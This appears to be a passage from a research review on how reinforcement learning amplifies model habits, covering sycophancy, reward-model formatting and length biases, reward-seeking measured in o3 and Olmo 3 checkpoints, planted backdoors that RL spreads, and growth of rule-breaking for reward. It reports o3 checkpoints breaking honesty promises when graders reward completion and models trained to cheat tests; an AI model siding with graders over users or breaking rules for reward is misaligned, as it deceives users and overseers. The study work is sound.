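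According to Stanford University's *Sexual Selection*, the experiment used nine groups of four males. In each group, researchers shortened one male's tail and used the cut feathers to lengthen another's. They cut a third male's tail and glued it back at its original length, and gave the fourth only a leg band. The last two birds let them separate the effect of tail length from the effect of capture and handling. An edit to a model's response needs a similar control. A language model that inserts a phrase may also reword the rest of the response, so researchers should also score a version that the model has rewritten without adding the phrase.

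Training logs can also help show whether a habit is rewarded directly or only helps or accompanies correct answers. When every answer in a group is right, a grader that checks only correctness gives them all the same score, so none has an advantage and the habit stops rising. If the scorer also rewards the habit itself, the habit keeps rising, and dividing advantages by the small standard deviation of the group's scores can speed this up.

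### When the scorer prefers agreement

Agreement with a user's mistaken belief can spread because copying pays, as in the arithmetic experiment, but reward models may also score it higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this second route. They consider the policy that is optimal under a reference penalty. In the notation used here, with β as the penalty weight, its probabilities are those of the reference model multiplied by

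w = e^(r/β) / Z

where r is the reward and Z is the number that makes the weights average 1. The total change in a habit is then Cov(h, e^(r/β))/Z. This is the Price equation again, applied to the whole move from the reference model to the optimum instead of a single update.

When the penalty is strong, the direction of change depends only on whether responses with the habit have a higher average reward. When it is weak, a few very high scores can matter more than the average, so comparing averages can give the wrong direction. Suppose nine tenths of the responses with a habit score 0 and the rest score 5, while every response without the habit scores 1. Responses with the habit then average half a point less than the others. With a penalty strength of β = 5, the habit's odds at the optimum are 4% lower than in the reference model. With β = 1, they are nearly six times as high as in the reference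 model.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

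The researchers then generated several responses per prompt with a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The researchers had measured the reward gap on another model's responses, so the result is some evidence that such a gap carries over between models.

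The gap doesn't prove that agreement itself earned the higher score. The researchers produced the two sets of responses by instructing a model to agree with the user or correct them, and those instructions may also have affected tone or length. Editing the responses would not easily isolate the effect of agreement either, because changing a correction into agreement means changing much of the content.

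### Side effects in tame foxes

Soubki and colleagues also compare hitchhiking to an experiment on silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. He selected foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations some reportedly had floppy ears, spotted coats and curled tails. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, dispute this account. The foxes descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where most of these traits were already present, and the population was so small that genetic drift could have produced large differences. A reply, *Defining the domestication syndrome*, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but argues that domesticated animals do share a small core of traits.

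Lord and colleagues propose that a real side effect of selection should appear or increase sharply when selection begins, be more common in the selected population, and be associated with the selected trait in individual animals. A researcher could check a language model's habit in a similar way by measuring it before training, comparing runs with different rewards, and testing whether high-scoring responses show it more often. Several runs with different random seeds would help rule out drift.

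### An identity, not a forecast

The main objection to the Price equation is that it is true of any change. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, reports that critics have compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank replies that much of mathematics consists of writing the same quantity in a more useful form. Gardner also defends the equation as a general definition of selection, but agrees that it does not predict the outcome in any particular case.

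Soubki and colleagues accept this limit and describe their method as accounting. They need the updated model to calculate the weights, and with that model they could sample new responses and count the habit directly. But the calculation separates selection from transmission, and for small updates it is more precise than counting. In the later updates of the internal-feature experiment, the 512 weighted responses gave about as much precision as 470 equally weighted ones. If the weights were roughly independent of a feature, the random error in the estimated change in that feature would be about a fifth of the error from comparing two new samples of 512 responses.

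The equation also can't be applied repeatedly to predict a habit's future frequency, as *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out, because it gives only the new average. The next change depends on how the habit is distributed among right and wrong answers. In the four-response example, the update raises the phrase's frequency to 52.5% and lowers its covariance with correctness from 0.100 to 0.0935, which can't be calculated from the new frequency alone. If the weights of right and wrong answers again differed by 0.25, the phrase would next rise by 2.3 percentage points instead of 2.5.

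A forecast therefore needs an assumption about how the covariance will change. The growth laws for selection assume a constant reward gap, and the forecast for Reflection's model Beam builds on one of them. Such an assumption can fail. In the GSM8K experiment, the features' correlation with correctness before training generally indicated which way they would move, but they levelled off after three to five updates, which a projection at the initial rate of change would have missed.

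## Habits that pay in many tasks against habits that pay in one

Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on many kinds of task at once, such as programming, mathematics and conversation. The model uses the same weights for all of them, so rewards in one task also change its behaviour in others. A habit that is rewarded slightly in many tasks can therefore spread faster than one that is rewarded strongly in a single task.

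Suppose every update uses rollouts from 20 tasks. A general habit, such as rereading the question, slightly raises reward in all of them, and each task's rollouts raise the habit's log-odds in that task by 0.002 per update. A narrow habit, such as a trick for one type of geometry problem, raises reward only in its own task, where its log-odds rise by 0.02 per update. Let c be the *transfer*, the share of a log-odds gain in one task that carries over to each of the others. The general habit then gains 0.002 × (1 + 19c) per update in every task. The table shows how long the general habit takes to grow from 1% to 50% of responses if these gains stay constant.

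| Transfer (c) | Gain in log-odds per update | Updates from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 2,298 |
| 10% | 0.0058 | 792 |
| 25% | 0.0115 | 400 |
| 50% | 0.021 | 219 |
| 100% | 0.04 | 115 |

The narrow habit takes 230 updates in its own task, however much transfer there is. With full transfer, the general habit takes half as many, although it adds only a tenth as much reward in any one task. The two habits grow equally fast when the transfer, c, is 9/19, or about 47%.

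Transfer can also spread a habit to tasks where it isn't rewarded. The narrow habit gains 0.02c per update in each of the other 19 tasks, if it can appear there and does no harm. The spread of goblin mentions in OpenAI's models to answers without the personality prompt may be an example.

Now suppose a habit gains 0.002 per update in each of 19 tasks but loses 0.05 in the twentieth. With full transfer, it has a net loss of 0.012 per update in every task, so it disappears from all 20 because of the loss in one. If the transfer fraction c is below about 14%, the habit grows in the 19 tasks and shrinks in the twentieth, and the policy learns to use it only where it raises the reward.

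### Where transfer comes from

Let zᵢ be a habit's log-odds in task i, and let ∇zᵢ be the direction in which to move the weights to raise it. Under the plain gradient, and ignoring everything else the rollouts teach, the change in task i is

Δzᵢ = Σⱼ ηgⱼ·pⱼ(1−pⱼ)·(∇zᵢ·∇zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all tasks j, including i itself. The dot product ∇zᵢ·∇zⱼ determines the transfer. If the network produces the habit in the same way in both tasks, the two gradients coincide and transfer is full. If the gradients are perpendicular, there is no transfer. If they point in opposing directions, learning the habit in one task suppresses it in the other.

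With this formula, rare habits can also avoid the slow start they have under the plain gradient. Suppose a habit appears in 30% of a model's programs and 0.1% of its essays, with the same reward gap in both. The factor p(1−p) is 210 times as large for programs as for essays. Even if only a tenth of the gain transfers, the habit grows about 20 times as fast in essays as it would from essay rewards alone. Transfer can also work against a rare habit, as it probably did with the hammer in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle games.

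### The behavioral selection model

AI safety researchers apply similar reasoning to the causes of a model's behaviour, as well as to habits visible in its text. Their *behavioral selection model* is about cognitive patterns, each defined as "a computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions" (quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). One example is a pattern that makes a robot grab whatever its trash detector finds near the centre of its view. A pattern's influence is how differently the AI would have acted without it.

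In the model, a pattern's influence depends on how likely the pattern was initially and how strongly it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern reinforced. This resembles Bayesian updating, in which evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis from their prior value. The growth law for constant selection has the same form, with selection in place of evidence.

Different patterns can lead to the same behaviour. A model may write correct programs because it tries to do what the user wants, or because it works out what the tests check. If both patterns succeed equally often, reward favours neither, and which one grows depends more on how often each appeared at the start and how much each transfers between tasks. Calling either pattern a motivation is a way of predicting what the AI will do, and doesn't imply that a distinct part of the network corresponds to it. Betley thinks descriptions closer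 to how training works could improve alignment research.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post proposing toy scaling laws, applies the behavioral selection model to *reward-seeking*. It loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting to achieve reward and then acts accordingly. The toy model sorts every rollout into one of two types, with or without such reasoning. In each environment (a set of tasks with its own grader), the expected reward is

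R = p·x + (1−p)·y

where p is the frequency of reward-seeking, x is the average reward of reward-seeking responses and y is the average reward of the others. The post calls x the reward-seeking skill and y the local skill. A local skill might be a set of rules of thumb that work in one environment.

Gradient ascent on R raises the log-odds of reward-seeking in proportion to p(1−p)(x−y), so reward-seeking grows as long as its skill, x, is higher than the local skill, y. But both skills improve in proportion to how many rollouts use them. If reward-seeking starts out rare, the local skill gets nearly all the practice and may catch up before reward-seeking has spread. Selection then stops, because rollouts in the toy model can score perfectly whether or not they consider the grader. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a large enough lead in skill, or if its skill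 improves much faster.

Adding environments favors reward-seeking over local skills if reward-seeking transfers between environments and local skills hardly do. Every environment then strengthens reward-seeking, while each local skill improves only as fast as before. *Physics of RL* defines the *critical diversity* as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking outcompetes local skills. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher the critical diversity, and a log-log plot of this relationship is nearly a straight line.

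A simplified calculation gives one possible reason for the straight line. Suppose reward-seeking transfers fully, local skills don't transfer at all, and the lead in skill shrinks at a fixed rate. Under the plain gradient, the time a rare habit takes to spread is roughly inversely proportional to its starting frequency, p₀. A habit that starts ten times rarer must grow about ten times as fast to spread before its lead disappears, which takes about ten times as many environments. Under constant selection, the growth rate it needs depends only on its starting log-odds. The table compares the two rules, both scaled to need 10 environments at a starting frequency of 1%.

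| Starting frequency | Environments needed, plain gradient | Environments needed, constant selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 94 | 15 |
| 0.01% | 926 | 20 |

On logarithmic axes, the plain-gradient results lie almost on a straight line, while the other results bend and rise far more slowly. This difference greatly affects forecasts. A pattern that is a hundred times rarer is safe under the plain-gradient rule until training becomes nearly a hundred times as varied, but under the other rule it is safe only until training becomes twice as varied.

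*Physics of RL* also describes simulations with up to 10,000 different environments, each represented by a point in an abstract space. Transfer between two environments weakened with distance, and the starting frequencies and learning speeds varied at random. The boundary had a similar shape and similar slopes in three versions of the space, though the post leaves the reason open. Only the slopes are comparable, because the simulations rescaled each space to bring the critical diversities into a convenient range.

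These results assume that reward-seeking earns more on average and transfers at least as well as the direct skills. The second assumption is doubtful for some skills. A reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic probably generalises well without reward-seeking. A model that learns arithmetic in one environment has less to gain from thinking about the grader in the next. However, the toy model treats reward-seeking and direct skills as separate. If practice without reward-seeking also improved the responses that use reward-seeking, as seems likely, direct skills would have more trouble catching up and reward-seeking would win more easily.

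There is some evidence for the first assumption. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic found differences in Claude Fable 5's internal activity between environments that were easier and harder to cheat. These differences grew during training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So the representation apparently helped the model earn reward, although suppressing it could also have disrupted other useful processing.

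### More variety for the same amount of computing

Apollo Research developed a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition to replace qualitative arguments of this kind with measurements, so that developers can change the training pressure that causes a misaligned trait instead of only treating the symptom. Van der Weij and colleagues verified the framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same amount of compute favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

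The condition about computing matters because adding tasks to a batch of fixed size leaves fewer rollouts for each one. In the example with 20 tasks, if all the rollouts came from one task instead, each habit would gain 20 times as much from that task, or 0.04 per update for the general habit and 0.4 for the narrow one. In the next table, the general habit is assumed to transfer fully, and each task has its own narrow habit.

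| Number of tasks | General habit's gain per update | Each narrow habit's gain in its own task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

The general habit overtakes the narrow ones here because more varied tasks leave each narrow habit with less training, not because they make the general habit grow faster. When only a fraction c of each gain transfers between tasks, the general habit grows more slowly too, and it takes 1 + 9/c tasks to draw level. That is 19 tasks when half of each gain transfers and 91 when a tenth does. In *Physics of RL*, by contrast, training continues until nothing changes, so the amount of computing is not a constraint.

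Training in more varied environments, a standard remedy, would remove many bad shortcuts but could strengthen reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward. Placing the coin elsewhere in some levels would make running to the right a losing strategy. Variety may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards will score well in every new environment. More variety would also strengthen good general habits, such as checking an answer before giving it.

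### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what its grader rewards behave identically whenever the developers and the grader agree. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models had learned about graders and measured how much the models' behaviour changed. They define reward-seeking as this sensitivity to what a model has learned about graders. The definition covers models that value reward for its own sake and models that pursue it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

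To change a model's beliefs, the researchers fine-tuned it on invented articles, memos and other documents that treated a claim as true. They did this instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. For instance, when they showed GPT-5.5 a conflict between a grader's preferences and users' preferences, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

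The first version of the method failed to identify which authority the researchers had trained a model to please. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership also adopted a coding style after reading that European Union law favoured it, because it reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law. OpenAI's post on the study describes another problem, that the documents might simply make a style more salient.

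The final version sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that graders prefer, say, list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer explicit loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂

where R₁ is the rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them, R₂ is the rate when the other authority does, and logit is another name for log-odds. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. For each authority, the model read about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. On short Python tasks, the revised method correctly identified the authority that each of the three test models had learned to please.

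Højmark and colleagues then applied it to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They used three matters of coding style and 14 evaluations. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When two of the other authorities conflicted, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents.

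Another test involved honesty. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion and the leadership prefers honesty | Promise broken when the preferences are reversed | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership preferred completion in that case, so it was not simply more dishonest.

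These rates also allow a rough estimate of how common grader-following was. If every response follows the grader, the leadership or neither, in the same proportions under both sets of documents, then the difference between the two rates is the share that follows the grader minus the share that follows the leadership. Under this assumption, between 16% and 40% of responses followed the grader at the early checkpoint and between 78% and 87% at the late one, so the log-odds of grader-following rose by at least 1.7. But the documents also made honesty more prominent in general, so the proportions may have differed between the two sets.

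The results fit the idea that a broadly useful strategy grows under reinforcement learning, but they don't test whether a variety of training environments causes the growth. All the checkpoints came from one run, and no experiment varied the number of environments. The increase was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and all the evaluations involved coding. A later checkpoint might also follow the grader more because it has a clearer concept of what a grader is. Under Højmark and colleagues' definition, this would be an increase in reward-seeking, but the model would not necessarily value the grader's approval more than before.

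A second experiment is more direct evidence of transfer. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Training the model to exploit graders in one way evidently also made it more responsive to graders in situations outside that training.

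### The attempt to reproduce it on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model. Its developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. Vigji used broadly the same design, with synthetic documents that taught checkpoints what the grader liked and what another authority liked, but the effect did not appear. Vigji did the work during an AI safety course and published the code, documents and evaluation outputs, so others can check the result. OpenAI has not released the o3 checkpoints.

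The null result is evidence against the broad claim that RLVR makes any language model a reward-seeker. It is weaker evidence about o3, because Olmo 3 went through SFT and preference training with DPO before RLVR, whereas Højmark and colleagues chose o3 checkpoints that had received no safety training. Preference training could make reasoning about graders rarer at the start of RLVR, so that RLVR could take much longer to make it common.

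Measurements of a related trait in Olmo 3 make this more plausible. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* tracked how often the model mentioned that it might be being evaluated. It did so in about 1% of responses during pretraining. SFT raised the rate substantially, DPO reduced it sharply, and RLVR raised it again. The rate roughly doubled between the 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which differ only in about three extra weeks of RLVR.

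RLVR made Olmo models mention evaluations more often. But a model may well learn to notice evaluations without coming to prefer what their graders reward. The awareness study also suggests that training length matters. If reward-seeking behaves similarly, a checkpoint from the end of Olmo 3's original run might still be in the slow early phase.

OpenAI probably also trained o3 with far more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 received, and on more varied tasks. This would favour reward-seeking according to both *Physics of RL* and Apollo Research's framework. Højmark and colleagues also expect more capable models to have clearer concepts of graders, users and developers. A weaker model may learn facts from documents about graders that it can repeat but doesn't use while writing code. In some environments in the group's own experiments, models seldom recalled the documents' claims.

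The size of an effect also determines whether a replication can detect it. With 300 responses per condition and rates near 50%, the change in the gap between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 0.23 in log-odds, not counting differences between fine-tuning runs. A single evaluation could detect the rise of about 3.5 in o3's promise-breaking but would often miss a rise of 0.3.

The theory fits both results too easily, since a low starting frequency, weak transfer or a short run would each explain a null result after the fact. *Physics of RL* proposes experiments in which researchers set these quantities in advance. They would use SFT to make reward-seeking reasoning common enough to study, measure how much it improves the reward in each environment, and train separate copies of the model on one environment or several. If the toy model is right, copies trained on more environments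 should need a smaller boost from SFT before reward-seeking takes over.

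## Measured growth of format, length and other reward-model biases

Bold text and lists are easier to measure than reward-seeking because a program can detect them and an editor can remove them without changing the rest of the response. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) traced preferences for such formatting from human judgments to reward models and then to trained policies.

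### How strongly graders prefer formatting

They first compared the preferred and rejected answers in existing datasets. In one, users had judged about 50,000 pairs of answers from more than 70 models. In another, GPT-4 had judged about 170,000 pairs from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each model's answers with GPT-4's own.

| Feature | Humans: preferred answers | Humans: rejected answers | GPT-4: preferred answers | GPT-4: rejected answers |
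|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| List | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Emoji | 0.73% | 0.62% | 1.99% | 1.40% |
| Link | 1.20% | 1.08% | 1.58% | 1.32% |
| Average length | 192 words | 160 words | 325 words | 239 words |

The odds of bold text were 1.7 times as high in answers humans preferred as in those they rejected. For GPT-4's preferences, the ratio was 3.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that humans don't share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links, although the answers humans preferred were also slightly more likely to contain them. These differences don't prove that graders reward formatting, since better models may use more of it.

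For a cleaner test, the researchers removed a feature from answers that contained it and had each scorer compare the two versions, using 200 pairs per feature. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the scorer chose the version with the feature, with ties counted as half. All the scorers except GPT-4 Turbo are open models.

| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Opening such as "Sure" |
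|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90 | 76 | 87 | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99 | 89 | 97 | 78 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model | 97 | 94 | 71 | 64 | 85 | 48 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 51 | 55 | 35 | 27 | 29 |
| FsfairX | 96 | 69 | 15 | 29 | 65 | 60 |
| OffsetBias | 78 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 31 |
| Zephyr | 38 | 50 | 27 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

(The paper's more detailed results imply 82% for Zephyr on lists and 71% for GPT-4, so those two entries are uncertain.)

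Six of the seven scorers favoured bold text, but they disagreed sharply about emojis. Training with Skywork-Critic would probably produce more emojis, and training with FsfairX fewer. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to remove several known biases, had a weaker preference for bold text than the original but a stronger one for lists.

Formatting could also outweigh content. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 preferred a slightly more rigorous solution to a trigonometry problem until the researchers put parts of the weaker solution in bold.

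These win rates measure how consistent a preference is but give little information about its size. A reward model that always added a thousandth of a point for bold text would score the bold version higher every time, but during training other differences in score could outweigh that bonus.

### How few examples tilt a reward model

Reward models learn such preferences from the comparisons they train on. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy: if raters favour answers that affirm a user's view, the learned reward will favour agreement.

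To find out how much biased data it takes to affect a reward model, Zhang and colleagues started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of model answers scored by GPT-4. They removed every example with the relevant formatting, then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had the formatting. The percentages they report correspond to round numbers of pairs if the full dataset had 71,600 pairs.

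| Pairs added | Share of the dataset | Bold version chosen, after adding bold pairs | List version chosen, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The effect of the first 100 bold pairs could be chance, because a result near 50% on 200 test pairs has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The effect of the first 100 list pairs is far too large for that. However, the design made the reward model easy to bias, because the rest of the data contained no formatted answers and so nothing that contradicted the added pairs.

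Ordinary data can produce an even stronger bias. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback, with its formatted answers left in and nothing added, preferred bold versions 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

### From a preference to a habit

The simplest way to apply a reward model is *best-of-n* selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The policy doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Meta's Llama-3-8B-it, which already used a lot of formatting, and a reward model biased towards bold text and lists. On matched pairs, this reward model chose the bold version 83% of the time and the list version 80% of the time. As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

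These increases are small for such intense selection, and they allow a rough estimate of the standardised reward gap. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 256 answers lies about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, and a small gap g raises a habit's log-odds by about 2.8g. The log-odds rose by 0.37 for bold text and 0.31 for lists, which gives gaps of about 0.13 and 0.11. With a gap of 0.13, a bold answer outscores a different, plain answer to the same prompt about 54% of the time, compared with 83% when the two answers are otherwise identical. The gap for bold text must be larger on some prompts, because selection can't change how often it appears on prompts where all the candidates use it or none do.

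The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B-it with DPO, using four reward models that differed only in the biased pairs added to their data. The policy used more bold text when the reward model's data included extra bold pairs. Since nothing else differed, the reward model's preference was a cause of the increase. But lists also became more common with the reward model that had received no biased pairs, even though it chose lists only 51% of the time. Lists may have spread there because they were correlated with something else the reward model favored, for instance if the better answers contained more of them.

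A third experiment compared training methods, using the reward model with both biases and starting from Llama-3-8B-SFT, which used little formatting. In *offline* DPO, the starting model wrote all the training answers in advance. In *iterative* DPO, the researchers split the prompts into three parts and had the latest policy write new answers for each. PPO also trains on the policy's own recent answers.

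| Training | Bold text | Gain in log-odds | Lists | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 0.37% | – | 27.0% | – |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 2.5 | 44.8% | 0.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 4.6 | 55.6% | 1.2 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 4.4 | 46.9% | 0.9 |

The starting figure for bold text is imprecise, since 0.37% of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts is only three answers.

Sampling new answers during training gives a rare habit more chances to be reinforced as it becomes more common. At a frequency of 0.37%, bold text would appear in about 2% of groups of five answers. At 4%, roughly its frequency after the first round of iterative DPO, it would appear in nearly a fifth. That round used a third of the prompts but produced about as much formatting as all of offline DPO.

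However, the methods also differed in their reference penalties. Iterative DPO replaced the reference model after each round, which lets a habit grow further, and PPO started with a penalty weight of 0.01 instead of DPO's 0.1. So the experiment can't show how much of the extra growth came from newly generated answers.

It also had no online run with an unbiased reward model, so it shows that both habits rose but not how much the added bias contributed. Other groups had trained two models from the same starting point, using reward models without the added pairs. Those models ended with bold text in 41.5% and 7.9% of answers, and the first figure is well above any that the deliberate bias produced.

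### Equal preferences, unequal growth

On matched pairs, the reward model preferred bold text and lists almost equally, with log-odds of 1.6 and 1.4. Under iterative DPO, the policy's log-odds of using bold text rose by 4.6, while its log-odds of using lists rose by 1.2. Multiplying the matched-pair preferences by a fixed factor would not have predicted both increases.

The squared-frequency law doesn't explain the difference either. With equal reward gaps, it predicts that the log-odds of lists initially rise about 50 times as fast as those of bold text, because lists were so much more common. The PPO result is harder to reconcile with the law, since PPO is a policy-gradient method like GRPO.

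Several things could have favoured bold text over lists. Zhang and colleagues found that the bold bias dominated when they added equal numbers of bold and list pairs, so they used twice as many list pairs. Bold text may therefore have had a larger gap in points even though the win rates were similar. List items often begin with a bold heading, so rewarding lists could also have spread bold text. Lists may also have been close to their limit, because many questions don't call for one. If only 65% of questions called for a list, the gain for lists among those questions would be 2.1 instead of 1.2.

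Forecasting a habit's growth requires its starting frequency and the reward gap among the policy's own responses, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* uses both.

### Length

Singhal and colleagues documented in 2023 that reward models tend to favour longer answers, and newer reward models still do. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of 0.37 and 0.27 in two tests. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues found an average absolute correlation of 0.32 across five reward models. If length and score both follow bell curves, a positive correlation of that size means the longer half of the answers score about half a standard deviation higher on average than the shorter half.

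Policies can respond strongly to a reward model's length bias. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant that rescaled rewards to discourage needless length kept the average at 1,178 tokens, and the model's benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so a large improvement evidently didn't require the extra length. But the variant changed how training used the reward, not the reward model's bias, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the growth that bias caused.

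The best evidence on that question comes from *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), in which the reward came from a critic, a network that estimates how good a response is. This critic favoured short responses. The researchers estimated how its score depended on length and subtracted a different proportion of that dependence in each of four runs. Responses became 35.2% shorter with no correction, and 4.2% shorter, 12.8% longer and 33.6% longer with progressively larger corrections. The runs differed only in the strength of the correction, so the differences between these results can be attributed to how the critic scored length. Responses still became longer under the full correction, although longer responses were no more likely to be correct.

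Lamparth and colleagues found one reason why such corrections can go wrong. A published method reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04, calculated across all prompts together. But within individual prompts, four of the five reward models then favoured shorter answers, three of them more strongly than they had previously favoured either longer or shorter ones. Under GRPO, only the correlation within prompts affects which answers training reinforces.

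Another experiment used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward. It included four runs at each of three penalty levels, one of which was zero. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, but it had side effects.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
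| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, both measures stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, which makes answers sound more confident as a side effect.

They also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't rule out such side effects. The proof compares four cases with the same reward model, correction and test results but different reference policies. In one case the correction works as intended, in another it works but also shifts a second bias, and in the other two it makes the policy worse. The reward model's effect depends on which features vary together in the policy's own responses, and a fixed test set may not contain those combinations.

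### Separating the scorer's bias from the policy's

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) measured how much a scorer preferred a harmless habit, using the word "AI", and how often a policy showed it. They used a model whose better answers tended to contain the word. GPT-4.1 ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and they trained a reward model on the rankings.

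Given two versions of an answer, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" about four times in five. But before reinforcement learning began, the reward model had already learned the opposite preference, because the word was correlated with quality in its training data. It chose the version with "AI" about three times in four. PPO then raised the word's frequency from about a fifth of the policy's responses to nearly all of them.

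The reward model's bias could have driven that rise, and so could the link between the word's use and the quality of the policy's own answers. Hahm and colleagues tested each without the other.

| Scorer favours the word | Word accompanies quality in the policy's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | PPO raised it from about 20% to practically 100% |
| No | Yes | It became more common under best-of-n selection |
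| Yes | No | PPO raised it from about 10% to 21% in one model, and from 11% to 15% in another |

The third row comes closest to isolating the scorer's preference. Its log-odds gains are about 0.9 and 0.4, compared with roughly 6 in the first row if "practically 100%" means 99%. This suggests that the link with quality accounts for most of the first row's gain. The sizes are not strictly comparable, because the third row used different models with their own reward models, and its figures come from the checkpoint with the best answers, which may not have been the last.

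### When the advantage is large

Most of these habits were already fairly common or had only a modest advantage. Yiming Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, studied a behaviour that someone had planted before ordinary reinforcement learning. It was extremely rare after SFT but earned much more reward than the model's own attempts at the tasks. The behaviour rose from 0–0.2% of cases to 40–98% on the kinds of input used in training, and appeared in 13–30% of held-out cases.

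The smallest rise consistent with these ranges is from 0.2% to 40%, which is 5.8 in log-odds and more than any gain in the format experiments. Starting at a low frequency evidently doesn't stop a behaviour from spreading when its advantage is large. Even under the plain gradient, a large gap can make up for the slow start. With a constant gap of 2 standard deviations, a behaviour that started at 0.1% would reach 50% sooner than one that started at 5% with a gap of 0.04 standard deviations.

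The behaviour spread because it helped the model earn reward, not because the scorer preferred it. Zhang recommends monitoring models during and after reinforcement learning, since a check after supervised fine-tuning could easily miss such a rare behaviour.

Behaviours that nobody planted can grow in the same way. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) counts how often models broke rules before and after reinforcement learning on tasks where breaking them could earn reward.

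| Group of tasks | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 1 of 48 attempts | 48 of 48 |
| Allocation | 24 of 48 | 42 of 48 |
| Nine API cases with no violations at the start | 0 of 36 | 32 of 36 |

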